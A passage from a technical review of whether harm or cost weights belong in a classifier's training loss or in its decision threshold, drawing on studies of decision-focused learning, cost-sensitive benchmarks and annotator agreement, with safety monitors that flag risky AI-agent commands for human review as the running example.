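Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, reach a similar conclusion for a broader class of problems, including those with nonlinear costs. They assume smooth costs and plenty of data. If the model can represent the true distribution, plain estimation is better in a strong sense: for any level of regret, it is no more likely than decision-based training to exceed it. If the model cannot represent the true distribution, the order reverses. The first result holds because plain estimation here means maximum likelihood, which gives the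 most precise estimates from large samples when the model is right. Cross-entropy training is also maximum likelihood, so part of the argument for leaving it unweighted is that it uses large samples efficiently.

The tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) makes the same distinction. Training on decisions filters out much of the information in the data, which helps when the model is too simple but otherwise slows learning.

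Accurately predicting the wrong quantity can also lead to bad decisions. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (Cameron, Hartford and colleagues, 2022) studies decisions whose losses combine several uncertain quantities. It constructs cases where predicting the average of each quantity before deciding does unboundedly worse than training on the decision, and others where this two-stage approach is optimal.

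The gap can grow without limit. Suppose the damage from an outage is the number of customers affected multiplied by the hours it lasts. In 99 cases out of 100 both numbers are zero, and in the remaining case both are 100. Each averages 1, so multiplying the averages gives an expected damage of one customer-hour, but the true average is 1% of 10,000, or 100 customer-hours. If the bad case were one in 1,000 and both numbers were then 1,000, the estimate would still be 1 but the true average would be 1,000. Multiplying the averages would be correct if the two quantities were independent. A developer can avoid the error without a decision-focused loss by training an ordinary model to predict customer-hours directly.

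### What the loss changed inside a neural network

Most of these theorems concern models far simpler than a modern network. Wen, Abeel and de Weerdt (2025), in their paper *Performance and interaction assessment of neural network architectures and bivariate smart predict-then-optimize*, examine what happens inside neural networks when the loss changes. In the main example, a wind farm must decide a day ahead how much electricity to promise to buyers. One network predicts the market price and another predicts the farm's output. The researchers trained the networks on squared error, regret, or mixtures of the two.

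Networks trained only on squared error led to the worst decisions. But six-layer networks trained on squared error and ones trained on regret had very similar weights for combining the inputs. They differed mostly in their biases, the constants that a network adds at each layer. The networks had apparently learned much the same patterns and then shifted their outputs.

This resembles the effect of a fixed harm weight, which an ideal classifier can account for by changing one constant in its final layer. But moving a threshold would not necessarily reproduce what Wen and colleagues found, because biases in earlier layers can also change how a network ranks items. If both versions of each network started from the same random weights, that could also explain some of the similarity.

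Wen and colleagues found that training on regret alone did not reliably give the lowest regret, and the gradient of the price network vanished several times, as theory predicts. They got better decisions by training on squared error until the networks stopped improving and only then introducing regret. This also cut the average training time from 1.23 to 0.79 hours. The first phase mattered most for the output network, whose predictions determine how much the farm can deliver. A developer of safety classifiers could try the same sequence, training first with ordinary cross-entropy to recognize harm and adding harm weights later. It might not work as well, because a very flexible network may learn almost the same thing whatever the weights.

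### What heavy weights cost when data are scarce

Large harm weights also make training depend on very few examples. A common measure of this is the effective sample size. If example *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, it is

(Σ*w*ᵢ)² / Σ*w*ᵢ².

The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. If the examples are independent and their losses have the same variance, a weighted average over all of them is as noisy as an unweighted average over a number of examples equal to the effective sample size. The effective sample size equals the actual number of examples when the weights are equal, and is smaller otherwise.

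Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, of which ten are grave and carry a weight of 1,000, while the other 990 carry a weight of 1. The weights add up to 10,990 and their squares to 10,000,990, so the effective sample size is 10,990² / 10,000,990, or about 12. This makes the average loss that training tries to reduce about nine times as noisy as it would be without weights. The table shows how quickly the effective sample size falls as the weight on the ten grave examples rises.

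| Weight on each grave example | Grave examples' share of total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 9% | 597 |
| 100 | 50% | 39 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 12 |

At a weight of 1,000, one wrongly labelled grave example has more influence than all 990 ordinary examples together. The model can also learn to treat quirks that the ten grave examples happen to share, such as the name of one company's database, as signs of grave harm.

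*Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) analyses this problem for weights that correct for a difference between training data and live data. The paper shows simple cases in which such weighting fails. Its guarantees on how far the weighted training loss can be from the true loss depend on the average squared weight, which also lowers the effective sample size when it is large. The paper uses this analysis to design a gentler form of reweighting. Capping the weight at 100 in the example above makes a similar trade-off. It raises the effective sample size from 12 to 39, but the loss no longer reflects the full severity of the worst cases.

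Applying the weights after training avoids part of this problem. An unweighted model can use all 1,000 examples to learn how likely harm is. A separate severity model still has only a few grave cases to learn from, but the resulting noise affects the severity estimate, not the probability. If people set a single severity for each kind of harm, no model has to learn severity from those ten examples, although the classifier still has to recognise the kind of harm.

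Collecting more grave examples helps both methods. If a developer found 1,000 different grave examples and gave each a weight of 10, the total weight would be the same as for ten examples weighted 1,000 each, but the effective sample size would be about 1,200. Copying the original ten a hundred times would add no information.

Liu suggests collecting labels where they could change a decision, which may not be where the model's predictions are least certain. If the plausible range for a command's expected harm is 20 to 60 minutes and a false alarm wastes one minute, more labels would narrow the range, but the monitor would block the command anyway. A range of 0.5 to 3 minutes is narrower, yet labels are more useful there because the right decision is still in doubt. This approach uses consequences to choose which data to label and leaves the loss unweighted.

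### When reviewers can read only so many items

In many systems, flagged items go to human reviewers, who can read only a fixed number, *k*, each day. The threshold then no longer depends on how bad a false alarm is. Reading one item means leaving another unread, so reviewers should read the *k* items with the highest expected harm. Suppose four commands are waiting and reviewers have time for two.

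| Command | Chance of harm | Severity in minutes | Expected harm in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overwrite a scratch file** | 90% | 5 | 4.5 |
| **Delete a working branch** | 60% | 20 | 12 |
| **Change access permissions** | 10% | 300 | 30 |
| **Delete the production database** | 2% | 1,800 | 36 |

Sorting by probability sends the scratch file and the branch to the reviewers, who prevent an expected 16.5 minutes of harm. Sorting by expected harm sends them the database and the permissions, and they prevent an expected 66 minutes. The regret from sorting by probability is the difference, 49.5 minutes. Liu notes that the regret formula applies to problems such as choosing the top *k* items.

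Here, an error matters only if it moves an item across the cut between second and third place. If the model overestimated the database's expected harm tenfold, at 360 minutes, the reviewers would still read the same two items. If it put the permissions change at 11 minutes rather than 30, the reviewers would read the working branch instead and prevent 18 minutes less harm. Ordinary measures of accuracy and ranking quality also count errors far below the cut.

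Some operators can't sort the queue because their reviewers take flags as they arrive. Flagging too much is then harmful, because weak flags take up time that reviewers need for strong ones. In the earlier example of a million actions, the monitor raised about 4,083 flags, of which 83 were correct. Reviewers who read 100 of the 4,083 at random would find about two harmful actions.

*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in services such as hospitals, where an alert makes a person more likely to receive scarce care. In its example, each of 100 people has a 10% chance of asking for the service, or 60% if the system flags them. With 40 places available, the system should flag the 60 people with the highest scores, which produces 40 requests on average. With ten places, given out at random among those who ask, it should flag only 30.

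The best model can also depend on capacity. In a simulation based on sepsis warnings from eight hospitals, up to 22.8% more people who needed care received it with a model whose AUROC was 0.806 than with one whose AUROC was 0.826, when each model used its best threshold. AUROC reflects performance at every threshold, including many that no operator with limited capacity would use. Chan and colleagues achieved these gains by choosing among finished models and thresholds, without retraining.

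Capacity is often uncertain, because staff fall ill or cases take longer than expected. *A new perspective on classification* (Vanderschueren, Baesens and colleagues, 2024) proves that sorting by expected reward is best however capacity varies. For a monitor, the expected reward is the expected harm that a review would prevent. Suppose there is a 90% chance that reviewers reach the first place in the queue and a 40% chance that they reach the second. Putting the database first and the permissions second prevents an expected 0.9 × 36 + 0.4 × 30 = 44.4 minutes, while the reverse order prevents 41.4. Moving the item with more preventable harm to a later place never helps, because reviewers are at least as likely to reach the earlier one.

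An operator with correct estimates of expected harm therefore doesn't need to train a model for a particular review capacity. If the model is limited, training it to get the top of the list right may help. The same paper tests this on 14 datasets covering fraud, credit, marketing and customer loss. It compares the expected profit from four models of the same general type, trained on different objectives, when capacity is limited and uncertain. A plain classifier scored 0.21 and a classifier trained on costs scored 0.29. A model trained to put the most profitable cases at the top, taking account of how likely staff were to reach each position, scored 0.36. The plain classifier had the lowest profit despite having the best average precision, a standard measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

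These results support training on consequences, but they don't show that it works better than weighting a plain classifier's probabilities afterwards. Vanderschueren and colleagues ranked the plain classifier's cases by probability, without multiplying by the money at stake. In fraud detection, the bank knows the size of each payment before anyone reviews it, so it could do that multiplication without changing the training.

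## Benchmark comparisons of weighted training and weighting afterwards

Two benchmark studies compare weighted training with weighting afterwards, and neither found that changing the loss helps in general. In *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?* (2022), Vanderschueren and colleagues used errors that cost money, such as missed card fraud. Kang and Mussmann mostly based how much each error counted on how far annotators agreed, or on how far a measurement lay from a cut-off. The best results on money depend on knowing what each case is worth before deciding, so they are weaker evidence against weighted training when that isn't known. When all cases had to share one threshold, weighted training usually did better.

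### Nine datasets in which errors cost money

Vanderschueren and colleagues used nine public datasets from fraud detection, direct marketing, customer retention and credit scoring. The datasets range from about 7,000 telecoms customers, 27% of whom left, to about 590,000 transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Costs vary from case to case. In the fraud datasets, investigating a payment costs 10 and missing a fraud costs the full amount of the payment. In the telecoms data, failing to spot a departing customer costs 12 of that customer's monthly bills, and wrongly flagging a loyal one costs two.

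The comparison covered three types of model: logistic regression, a neural network with one hidden layer, and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. Each type was trained once with each of three losses: plain cross-entropy, cross-entropy weighted by the cost of getting each case wrong, and the average expected cost of the decisions. Each of the nine resulting models was then tested with nine ways of setting the threshold, including the usual 0.5, the base rate, thresholds tuned on held-out data, and thresholds calculated from the costs, either separately for each case or once for all of them.

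The main measure, savings, compares a model with the cheaper of two blanket policies, flagging everything or flagging nothing. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that only matches the blanket policy scores 0. The table gives average savings over the nine datasets for four of the nine threshold rules. Recalibration here means replacing each score with the share of cases near that score that turned out positive, while keeping the scores in the same order.

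| Model and training loss | 0.5 for every case | One tuned threshold | Cost-based threshold for each case | The same, after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Logistic regression, plain** | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| **Logistic regression, weighted** | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| **Logistic regression, expected cost** | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| **Neural network, plain** | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
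| **Neural network, weighted** | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| **Neural network, expected cost** | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| **Gradient boosting, plain** | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| **Gradient boosting, weighted** | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| **Gradient boosting, expected cost** | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

A plain neural network and plain gradient boosting had the highest savings, 0.41 each, when every case had a separate threshold. The weighted neural network reached 0.40 at the default threshold. Once each model had its best threshold, only logistic regression gained from a cost-sensitive loss, with savings rising from 0.36 to 0.38.

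Differences this small may mean little, because savings varied widely between datasets. At a threshold of 0.5, the six models with cost-sensitive losses averaged savings of 0.66 on one card-fraud dataset and −0.03 on the charity-letter dataset that Zadrozny and Elkan had studied. The choice of threshold made a much larger difference, with the plain neural network saving 0.12 or 0.41 depending only on which threshold Vanderschueren and colleagues applied to its scores.

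### Counting the costs twice

The weighted neural network's savings fell from 0.40 to 0.13 when it used cost-based thresholds, because this counted the costs twice. Training had already raised the scores of expensive cases, and the formula then lowered their thresholds.

Passing a payment of 1,000 with a 0.1% chance of being fraudulent has an expected loss of 1, so the payment isn't worth an investigation that costs 10. A plain model with an accurate score of 0.001 gets this right, because the cost-based threshold for a payment of this size is 0.01. An ideal weighted model would score the same payment at about 0.09, which also gives the right decision at the default threshold of 0.5. But combining the weighted score with the cost-based threshold triggers the investigation, because 0.09 is above 0.01. The bank would end up investigating any payment of 1,000 with more than about a 1 in 9,900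 chance of fraud, spending 10 to prevent an expected loss of as little as about 0.10.

The neural network did about as badly when costs were counted twice as when they were ignored, since the plain version had savings of only 0.12 at a threshold of 0.5. Weighted scores did even worse with the base rate as the threshold, a common choice when positive cases are rare. Savings were −0.66 for the weighted neural network and −1.33 for weighted logistic regression, so the logistic regression cost more than twice as much as a blanket policy. Most of these losses came from the dataset where only 0.16% of payments were fraudulent.

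The Brier score is a simple check that can reveal the problem. It is the average squared error of a model's scores, so lower is better. The plain neural network scored 0.07 and the weighted one 0.16. Recalibrating the weighted network lowered its Brier score to 0.07 and raised its savings with case-by-case thresholds from 0.13 to 0.36.

Even after recalibration, the weighted network did worse than the plain one, probably because recalibration doesn't change the order of the scores. Suppose one payment of 1,000 has a 2% chance of being fraudulent and another of 50 has a 29% chance. An ideal weighted model would score both at about 0.67. Recalibration would then give both the same probability, which overstates the risk for the larger payment. The cost-based threshold also depends on payment size, so size is counted twice.

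A second set of runs supports this explanation. In these, Vanderschueren and colleagues trained with the dataset's average costs instead of each case's own costs. These weights should only shift the scores, so recalibration should undo nearly all of their effect. With case-by-case thresholds, the recalibrated neural network achieved savings of 0.40, the same as the plain network.

A team that inherits a safety classifier therefore needs to know how its developers weighted the loss. If the developers used one fixed weight, the team can recalibrate the scores and then apply its own weights. If they weighted each example by severity, the recalibrated scores may still be skewed towards severe cases, and multiplying them by severity would count part of the harm twice.

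### When the operator doesn't know what each case is worth

Vanderschueren and colleagues conclude that the choice of threshold matters more than the choice of loss. They recommend training a model with an ordinary loss and accounting for costs when making each decision. This works well for a bank that knows the size of each payment, but a monitor usually must act without knowing how much harm a command would do.

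In the column for one tuned threshold, which is closer to the monitor's situation, the weighted neural network saved 0.39 and the plain one 0.35. Weighted logistic regression saved 0.37 and the plain version 0.30. Weighted and plain gradient boosting both saved 0.36, although training on expected cost raised this to 0.39. These results fit the theoretical case for severity weights.

Weighting by each case's own cost also moved costly cases up the ranking. Among positive cases, the rank correlation between the weighted neural network's scores and the costs was 0.16 with each case's own cost as its weight and −0.10 with average costs. The plain models tended to rank better on AUROC, but among the nine models only the difference from the worst, logistic regression trained on expected cost, was statistically significant. *Instance-dependent cost-sensitive learning* (Vanderschueren, Verbeke and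 colleagues, 2022) likewise found that case-by-case costs improved cost-based measures and worsened error-based ones.

These experiments did not include the two-model method, which multiplies a predicted probability by a predicted severity. The plain neural network's savings were 0.41 with the true costs and 0.35 with a single threshold. Good severity estimates might recover much of that difference, and weighted training would then have no advantage.

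### Why the simplest model gained most

A linear model separates flagged items from passed ones with a straight boundary. Moving the threshold shifts this boundary without changing its angle, whereas training with a different loss can change both its position and its angle. Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe (2025), in *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-consistency*, construct a case in which this matters even with unlimited data. Items have two features, and the best boundary is a straight line whose angle depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Plain cross-entropy always gives the boundary the same angle, and they prove that no threshold can correct it.

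In their simulation of this case, the average cost was 0.395 for a plain model with a tuned threshold and 0.364 for one trained with weighted cross-entropy. They found a similar gap in a dataset of German loan applicants, where one kind of error costs five times as much as the other. Over 100 runs with 500 examples each, the average cost was 0.796 for the plain model, 0.685 after tuning its threshold, and 0.627 with weighted training. When they replaced the linear model with a four-layer neural network, the gap between the losses narrowed.

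Weighting is not guaranteed to work. Finocchiaro and colleagues also construct a case in which weighted cross-entropy gives the wrong angle, and on two three-class problems it did about as well as plain cross-entropy or slightly worse. Their results are still a reason to test weighting on linear probes and to expect less from it on larger classifiers.

### Weights that only make up for rarity

Developers often increase the weight on a class because it is rare rather than because missing it does more harm, so researchers have had many more chances to compare fixed weights with thresholds. In *Balancing the Scales*, Abdelhamid and Desai (2024) tested 15 types of model on 30 datasets and scored them by F1, which combines recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct) into a number between 0 and 1. The average F1 was 0.556 with no adjustment, 0.594 with class weights and 0.617 with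 a tuned threshold, but the best method varied a lot between datasets.

*When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (Musayev, 2026) compared tuned thresholds alone with tuned thresholds plus class weights on 45 tasks. Average F1 rose by 0.059 with tuning alone and by 0.055 with tuning plus weights, though the second figure excludes neural networks because the software didn't accept weights for them. Two thirds of the tasks used artificial data.

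The paper's title refers to a dataset of card payments, 0.17% of them fraudulent. Tuning the threshold of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, made almost no difference on that dataset (−0.002), but across the 45 tasks it raised the F1 of random forests by 0.101, more than for any other type of model. A developer who tests weighting on a single set of harmful prompts could likewise be misled by a result that doesn't hold more generally.

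F1 doesn't measure whether the scores still work as probabilities. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) checked this on ten medical datasets covering 605,842 patients. They balanced the training data by duplicating rare cases, discarding common ones or generating artificial ones. None of these methods improved AUROC, and Brier scores, where lower is better, rose by 0.029 to 0.080. They didn't test weights in the loss, though duplicating rare cases is equivalent to giving them more weight.

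Distorted scores often go unnoticed. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a popular method for generating artificial examples, found that none of the 71 empirical studies it reviewed measured calibration. It also cites simulations in which recalibration did not always repair the distortion.

### Taking costs from annotators' agreement

Most safety labels come without a price. Kang and Mussmann suggest estimating the cost of an error from information that developers often already have. If ten annotators out of ten call a comment toxic, a classifier that disagrees has made a clear mistake. If they split six to four, either answer is defensible. The cost of an error on a comment is the size of

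log((votes for toxic + 1) / (votes against + 1)),

ignoring any minus sign. A ten-to-nil vote gives a cost of 2.40 and a six-to-four vote a cost of 0.34, about a seventh as much.

They also weight errors by distance from a threshold. For example, they define high blood pressure as a systolic reading above 130, so an error on a patient at 170 gets a weight of 40 and an error on a patient at 132 gets a weight of 2. If there is only one annotator, a rating of how clear-cut the case is can be used instead.

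Their metric, normalized excess cost, is the total cost of the items a classifier gets wrong divided by the total cost of all items. It equals the error rate when all costs are the same, and guessing at random gives 50% on average. Suppose five comments have ten-to-zero votes and five have six-to-four votes. A classifier that makes one mistake has an error rate of 10%, but its normalized excess cost is 2.5% if the mistake is on a split comment and 17.5% if it is on a unanimous one.

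On 1.8 million online comments, a simple classifier had the 5.3% error rate and 1.8% cost-weighted error mentioned earlier. One of Kang and Mussmann's models failed in training and flagged almost every comment, which produced a normalized excess cost of 97.3%. Never flagging anything would therefore score about 2.7%, and the working classifier removed only about a third of that cost. Toxic comments have so little weight in the total because they are rare and annotators agreed less about them.

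Normalized excess cost is therefore a poor guide to how well a classifier catches harm. Across the methods Kang and Mussmann tried on these comments, its rank correlation with F2, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight, was close to zero. An operator who cares mainly about missed harm would need to report misses and false alarms separately, or choose costs that give misses more weight.

### What happened when the costs went into training

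Kang and Mussmann then trained classifiers with these costs as weights, on the comments and three other real datasets. These contain barn photographs of turkeys, some of them injured; photographs of wild and cultivated plants, with costs based on ratings by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro; and health records for predicting high blood pressure. They also generated artificial data in which the inputs almost completely determine each item's cost. The table shows the average normalized excess cost over ten runs as a percentage, where lower is better.

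| Method | Toxic comments | Blood pressure | Injured turkeys | Wild plants | Artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain training** | 1.76 | 14.83 | 4.16 | 10.39 | 0.50 |
| **Weighted training** | 1.79 | 14.46 | 3.55 | 11.08 | 0.40 |
| **Plain training, Elkan's threshold** | 1.77 | 15.29 | 3.67 | 10.38 | 0.56 |
| **Focal loss, mild (γ = 1)** | 5.13 | 26.92 | 7.09 | 17.99 | 0.51 |
| **Focal loss, stronger (γ = 2)** | 97.34 | 82.11 | 95.25 | 90.26 | 17.99 |

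Weighted training improved results on the turkey data, worsened them on the plant data and made little difference on the comments and health records. Even the improvement on the turkey data is uncertain, because the 95% intervals for plain and weighted training overlap. Applying Elkan's threshold gave most of that improvement without changing the training.

The photograph classifiers in this table consist of a frozen image network, which turns each picture into numbers, and a linear model trained on top. When Kang and Mussmann trained the whole network, the result for the plants reversed, and weighting reduced the cost from 9.34% to 8.77%. Training the whole network had a larger effect than weighting. With plain cross-entropy, it cut the cost on the turkeys from 4.16% to 2.27%.

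Focal loss, a popular alternative, did badly throughout. It multiplies each example's cross-entropy by (1 − *p*)^γ, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. At γ = 2, the multiplier is 0.01 for an example with *p* = 0.9 and 0.25 for one with *p* = 0.5, so training concentrates on difficult examples. Kang and Mussmann attribute the poor results to this concentration, because the easy examples here were mostly the ones with high agreement, and therefore the ones on which errors counted heavily.

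That may not explain the near-total failures at γ = 2. For any item, the ideal output under focal loss is on the same side of 0.5 as the true probability, so a well-trained classifier should still make sensible decisions at that threshold. There may also have been a problem with how these models were trained, so the figures are weak evidence against focal loss in general. They do show that emphasising difficult examples is different from emphasising those where errors do more harm.

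### Can the model tell which errors are costly?

Kang and Mussmann conjecture that weighting helps to the extent that a model can predict the weights from its inputs. If it can't, the weights add noise. Suppose harmful commands that look identical to a monitor cause between 5 and 1,800 minutes of damage. The monitor must give them all the same score, so weighting the worst ones heavily doesn't help it tell them apart and makes training depend on fewer examples.

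The evidence for the conjecture is suggestive. Weighting reduced the cost by 20% on the artificial data, where costs are highly predictable. On the plant data, weighting began to help only when the whole network was trained, perhaps because it then learned features that predict the costs. But Kang and Mussmann did not measure how predictable the costs were in any of the real datasets, which would be the obvious test.

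The choice of weights may also have limited the effect of weighting. Both possible errors on an item carry the same weight, so missing a unanimously toxic comment is as bad as flagging a unanimously harmless one. With a threshold of 0.5, an ideal plain classifier flags a comment if more than half of comments like it are toxic. An ideal weighted classifier flags it if the toxic ones carry more than half of the total weight. These rules lead to different decisions only in special cases, for example when 40% of similar comments are unanimously toxic and the other 60% are harmless by six votes to four.

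In the artificial data, the rules always agree because the noise is symmetrical. The improvement from 0.50% to 0.40% must therefore come from learning more efficiently from a limited number of examples. Noise is most likely to flip the labels of items near the cut-off, and the weights make those items count for less. This is a real benefit, but it is different from teaching a monitor that a database deletion is worse than a lost log file. Taking consequences into account, through weighted training or weighting afterwards, could help far more when a monitor's misses do 1,800 times as much harm as its false alarms.

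### Agreement is not harm

Weighting errors by annotator agreement assumes that people agree most about the cases that matter most, which is often untrue of hate speech. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three annotators. In the test set, annotators disagreed about 50.5% of hateful posts but only 35.5% of normal ones.

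Suppose a developer uses these votes to train a classifier to detect hateful posts. If every disagreement is a two-to-one split, the agreement formula gives an average weight of about 0.89 to missing a hateful post and at least 1.04 to flagging a normal one, so the classifier would learn to treat misses as the less serious error.

Muhumuza and colleagues think it more likely that the annotators draw the line between hateful and merely offensive posts in different places than that they were careless. Annotators had highlighted the words that led to their decisions, and among pairs who disagreed about which side of that line a post fell on, 73% had highlighted substantially the same words. With three annotators per post, though, the researchers can't rule out some mistakes.

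People can also agree that a type of harm is serious while disagreeing about whether it has occurred. In *DisaBench* (2026), Kim, Tanase and Mallon asked four annotators with experience of disability to judge prompts and language models' replies. Prompts designed to elicit "erasure", in which a reply ignores a disability that matters to the question, scored 4.55 out of 5 for harm, among the highest of any category. But agreement on whether the replies were harmful was the second lowest of the twelve categories, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Weighting errors by agreement would make mistakes on those replies count for little. There were only ten such prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain.

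Agreement also depends on who the annotators are. Kang and Mussmann warn that annotators may disagree about content that affects marginalised groups only because few of them belong to those groups, and that developers could use the resulting low costs to excuse poor performance on that content. They recommend recruiting varied annotators, reporting who they were, and checking whether low agreement is concentrated on particular groups.

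*ModelCitizens* (2025) shows that annotators from outside a targeted group can underestimate or overestimate harm. They more often underestimated harm in content aimed at Asian people, but rated content aimed at Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. If nearly all the annotators are outsiders who miss the same harm, they will agree with one another, and the formula will heavily penalize the correct answer.

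Asking a language model for the costs is cheaper than asking people, but it may not give the same costs. Kang and Mussmann compared model ratings with human votes on 500 comments and 300 turkey photographs. The model agreed with people on 72.6% of the comment labels and 68.0% of the turkey labels, but the rank correlation between its costs and the human ones was only 0.087 for comments and 0.249 for turkeys. The plant results are therefore harder to interpret, because all their costs came from a model. The comparison covered ratings of how clear-cut each case is, so it doesn't show how well a model can rate severity.

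### From these benchmarks to a language-model monitor

The costs in the business datasets avoid the problem with agreement because lost money is a real consequence. But a loan default is easier to price than leaked credentials or help with a weapon. The business costs also come from simple formulas that people chose, such as counting a lost customer as 12 monthly bills. Vanderschueren and colleagues used the same formulas for training and evaluation, so their results don't show how weighted training performs when its weights are wrong.

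Neither study trained a large language model as a monitor. The only language model either trained was RoBERTa, a small one from 2019, which Kang and Mussmann used on the toxic comments. Autor and colleagues extend the comparison to neural networks for reading chest X-rays, which are still quite different from a model that monitors an agent's actions over many steps.

Recent work on language-model moderators mostly leaves the final trade-off between false alarms and misses until after training. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compares trained models by a weighted sum of their false-alarm and miss rates. The weights depend on the base rate of harmful content and on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest sum under most assumptions. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest when at most 5% of content was harmful, and Gemma-2-9B only when harmful content was common and misses were weighted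 heavily. An operator could therefore use harm weights to choose between existing models without training a new one.

*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to give each item a continuous score that rises with severity, and the operator then picks a threshold to suit how strict the service should be. Unlike severity-weighted cross-entropy, this makes severity part of what the model predicts. Multiplying the score by severity again would count the harm twice, the same mistake that lost the weighted neural network most of its savings.

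## Why weighting can weaken what a neural network learns

Vanderschueren and colleagues found that changing the loss often brings little benefit. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor and colleagues claim that it can make performance worse. They trained some neural networks on a weighted loss and others on the ordinary loss, then applied the weights to the ordinary networks' scores. The ordinary networks did better, even when judged by the weighted loss.

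Byrd and Lipton found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019) that weights can also stop having any effect if a network trains for long enough. Neither result comes from a safety classifier, but both bear on how to fine-tune a language model into one.

### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues describe a classifier as doing two jobs. It learns to tell the classes apart, and it chooses what score to output given what it has learned. They use "incentive" to mean only how far the loss falls when the network does one of these jobs better.

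The shift in scores from a fixed harm weight, such as the earlier one from 0.02 to 0.67, is entirely a matter of choosing rather than learning. In the lecture slides *MIT 14.662 Spring 2026, Lecture 3*, Autor (2026) explains the distinction using the curve that shows a classifier's recall at each false-positive rate. Learning produces a better curve, and choosing picks a point on it.

The same loss function governs both what the network learns and how it chooses. Weighting gives the right incentive for choosing, but it can reduce how much the loss falls when the network learns something.

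### What better information is worth at 99 to 1

If class weights sum to one, with 0.99 for harmful examples and 0.01 for harmless ones, the best output for items with a 50% chance of being harmful is 0.99. The average weighted loss on these items is then about 0.028, with 0.005 from the harmful items and 0.023 from the harmless ones. A network that learned exactly which of these items were harmful would reduce that loss to zero. In ordinary training, each class has a weight of 0.5, the best output is 0.5 and the loss is 0.347, so learning the same distinction would reduce the loss by about twelve times as much.

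The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities. The last column divides the value of slight evidence under weighting by its value without weighting, where slight evidence is evidence that moves the probability a little up or down.

| Probability of harm | Best output under weighting | Perfect information, unweighted | Perfect information, weighted | Slight evidence, weighted ÷ unweighted |
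|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.347 | 0.028 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.163 | 0.031 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.028 | 0.014 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.0040 | 0.0033 | 1.8 |

Over most of the range of probabilities, the best weighted output is close to 1, so learning more about an item hardly changes the output or the loss. Slight evidence is worth as much with weighting as without it at a probability of 1%, the threshold for a 99-to-1 decision, and worth more with weighting at lower probabilities.

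Weighting may suit an operator with one fixed threshold, who needs accurate scores only near it, but this depends on how the network learns to produce those scores. At the start of training, the network can't tell items apart, so if half the data is harmful, it rates every item about 50% likely to be harmful. Before it can separate items with a 0.5% chance of being harmful from items with a 2% chance, it has to learn the broad differences between harmful and harmless text, and the weighted loss falls very little as it learns them. Autor and colleagues accept that weighting could give the best incentives where this early learning is very easy.

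### What rescaling the weights changes

Multiplying both weights by a constant doesn't solve the problem. It makes every step of gradient descent larger, much as a higher learning rate would, but doesn't change the shape of the loss. Autor and colleagues rescaled the weights in their experiments for a different reason. They wanted weighted and unweighted training to begin with steps of the same size, so they chose a scale at which a network that outputs only each class's base rate has the same loss with and without weights.

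With two equally common classes, this rescaling gives weights of 1.98 and 0.02. A network that scores everything at 0.5 then has a loss of 0.693 in both weighted and ordinary training. In weighted training, it can cut that loss to 0.056 by raising every score to 0.99, without distinguishing harmful items from harmless ones. Raising every score therefore achieves about 92% of the possible improvement, and only the other 8% has to come from learning to tell the two classes apart. In ordinary training, all of the improvement has to come from that learning.

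The imbalance is milder when the emphasised class is rare. With two classes, a base rate of 0.3% and the same rescaling, perfect information would be worth about 0.008 with weighting and 0.020 without it. That is a ratio of two to five, rather than one to twelve. So the argument is strongest for balanced training sets, such as the matched pairs that Wu and Wei used for their safety probes.

### The X-ray and photograph experiments

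Autor and colleagues tested the argument on chest X-rays and small photographs. The X-rays came from a public collection, from which they kept the 91,324 images with a single label, either one of 14 conditions or "no finding". They trained a 121-layer network on 70% of these. The photographs came from CIFAR, a standard collection that comes in versions with 10 and 100 classes. On these they fine-tuned a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, a network of the same family as language models.

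In most of the tests, one class had 99 times the weight of any other. Another test on the X-rays weighted each class by its rarity. The table shows results at the best point in each run, averaged over five runs for each kind of training. Lower weighted loss and higher classification utility are better. Classification utility counts correct decisions in proportion to their class's weight.

| Emphasised class | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, weighting afterwards | Utility, weighted training | Utility, weighting afterwards |
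|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pneumonia** | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| **Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart)** | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| **Pneumothorax (collapsed lung)** | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| **Infiltration** | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| **All X-ray classes, by rarity** | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| **Cat (CIFAR-10)** | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| **Maple tree (CIFAR-100)** | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

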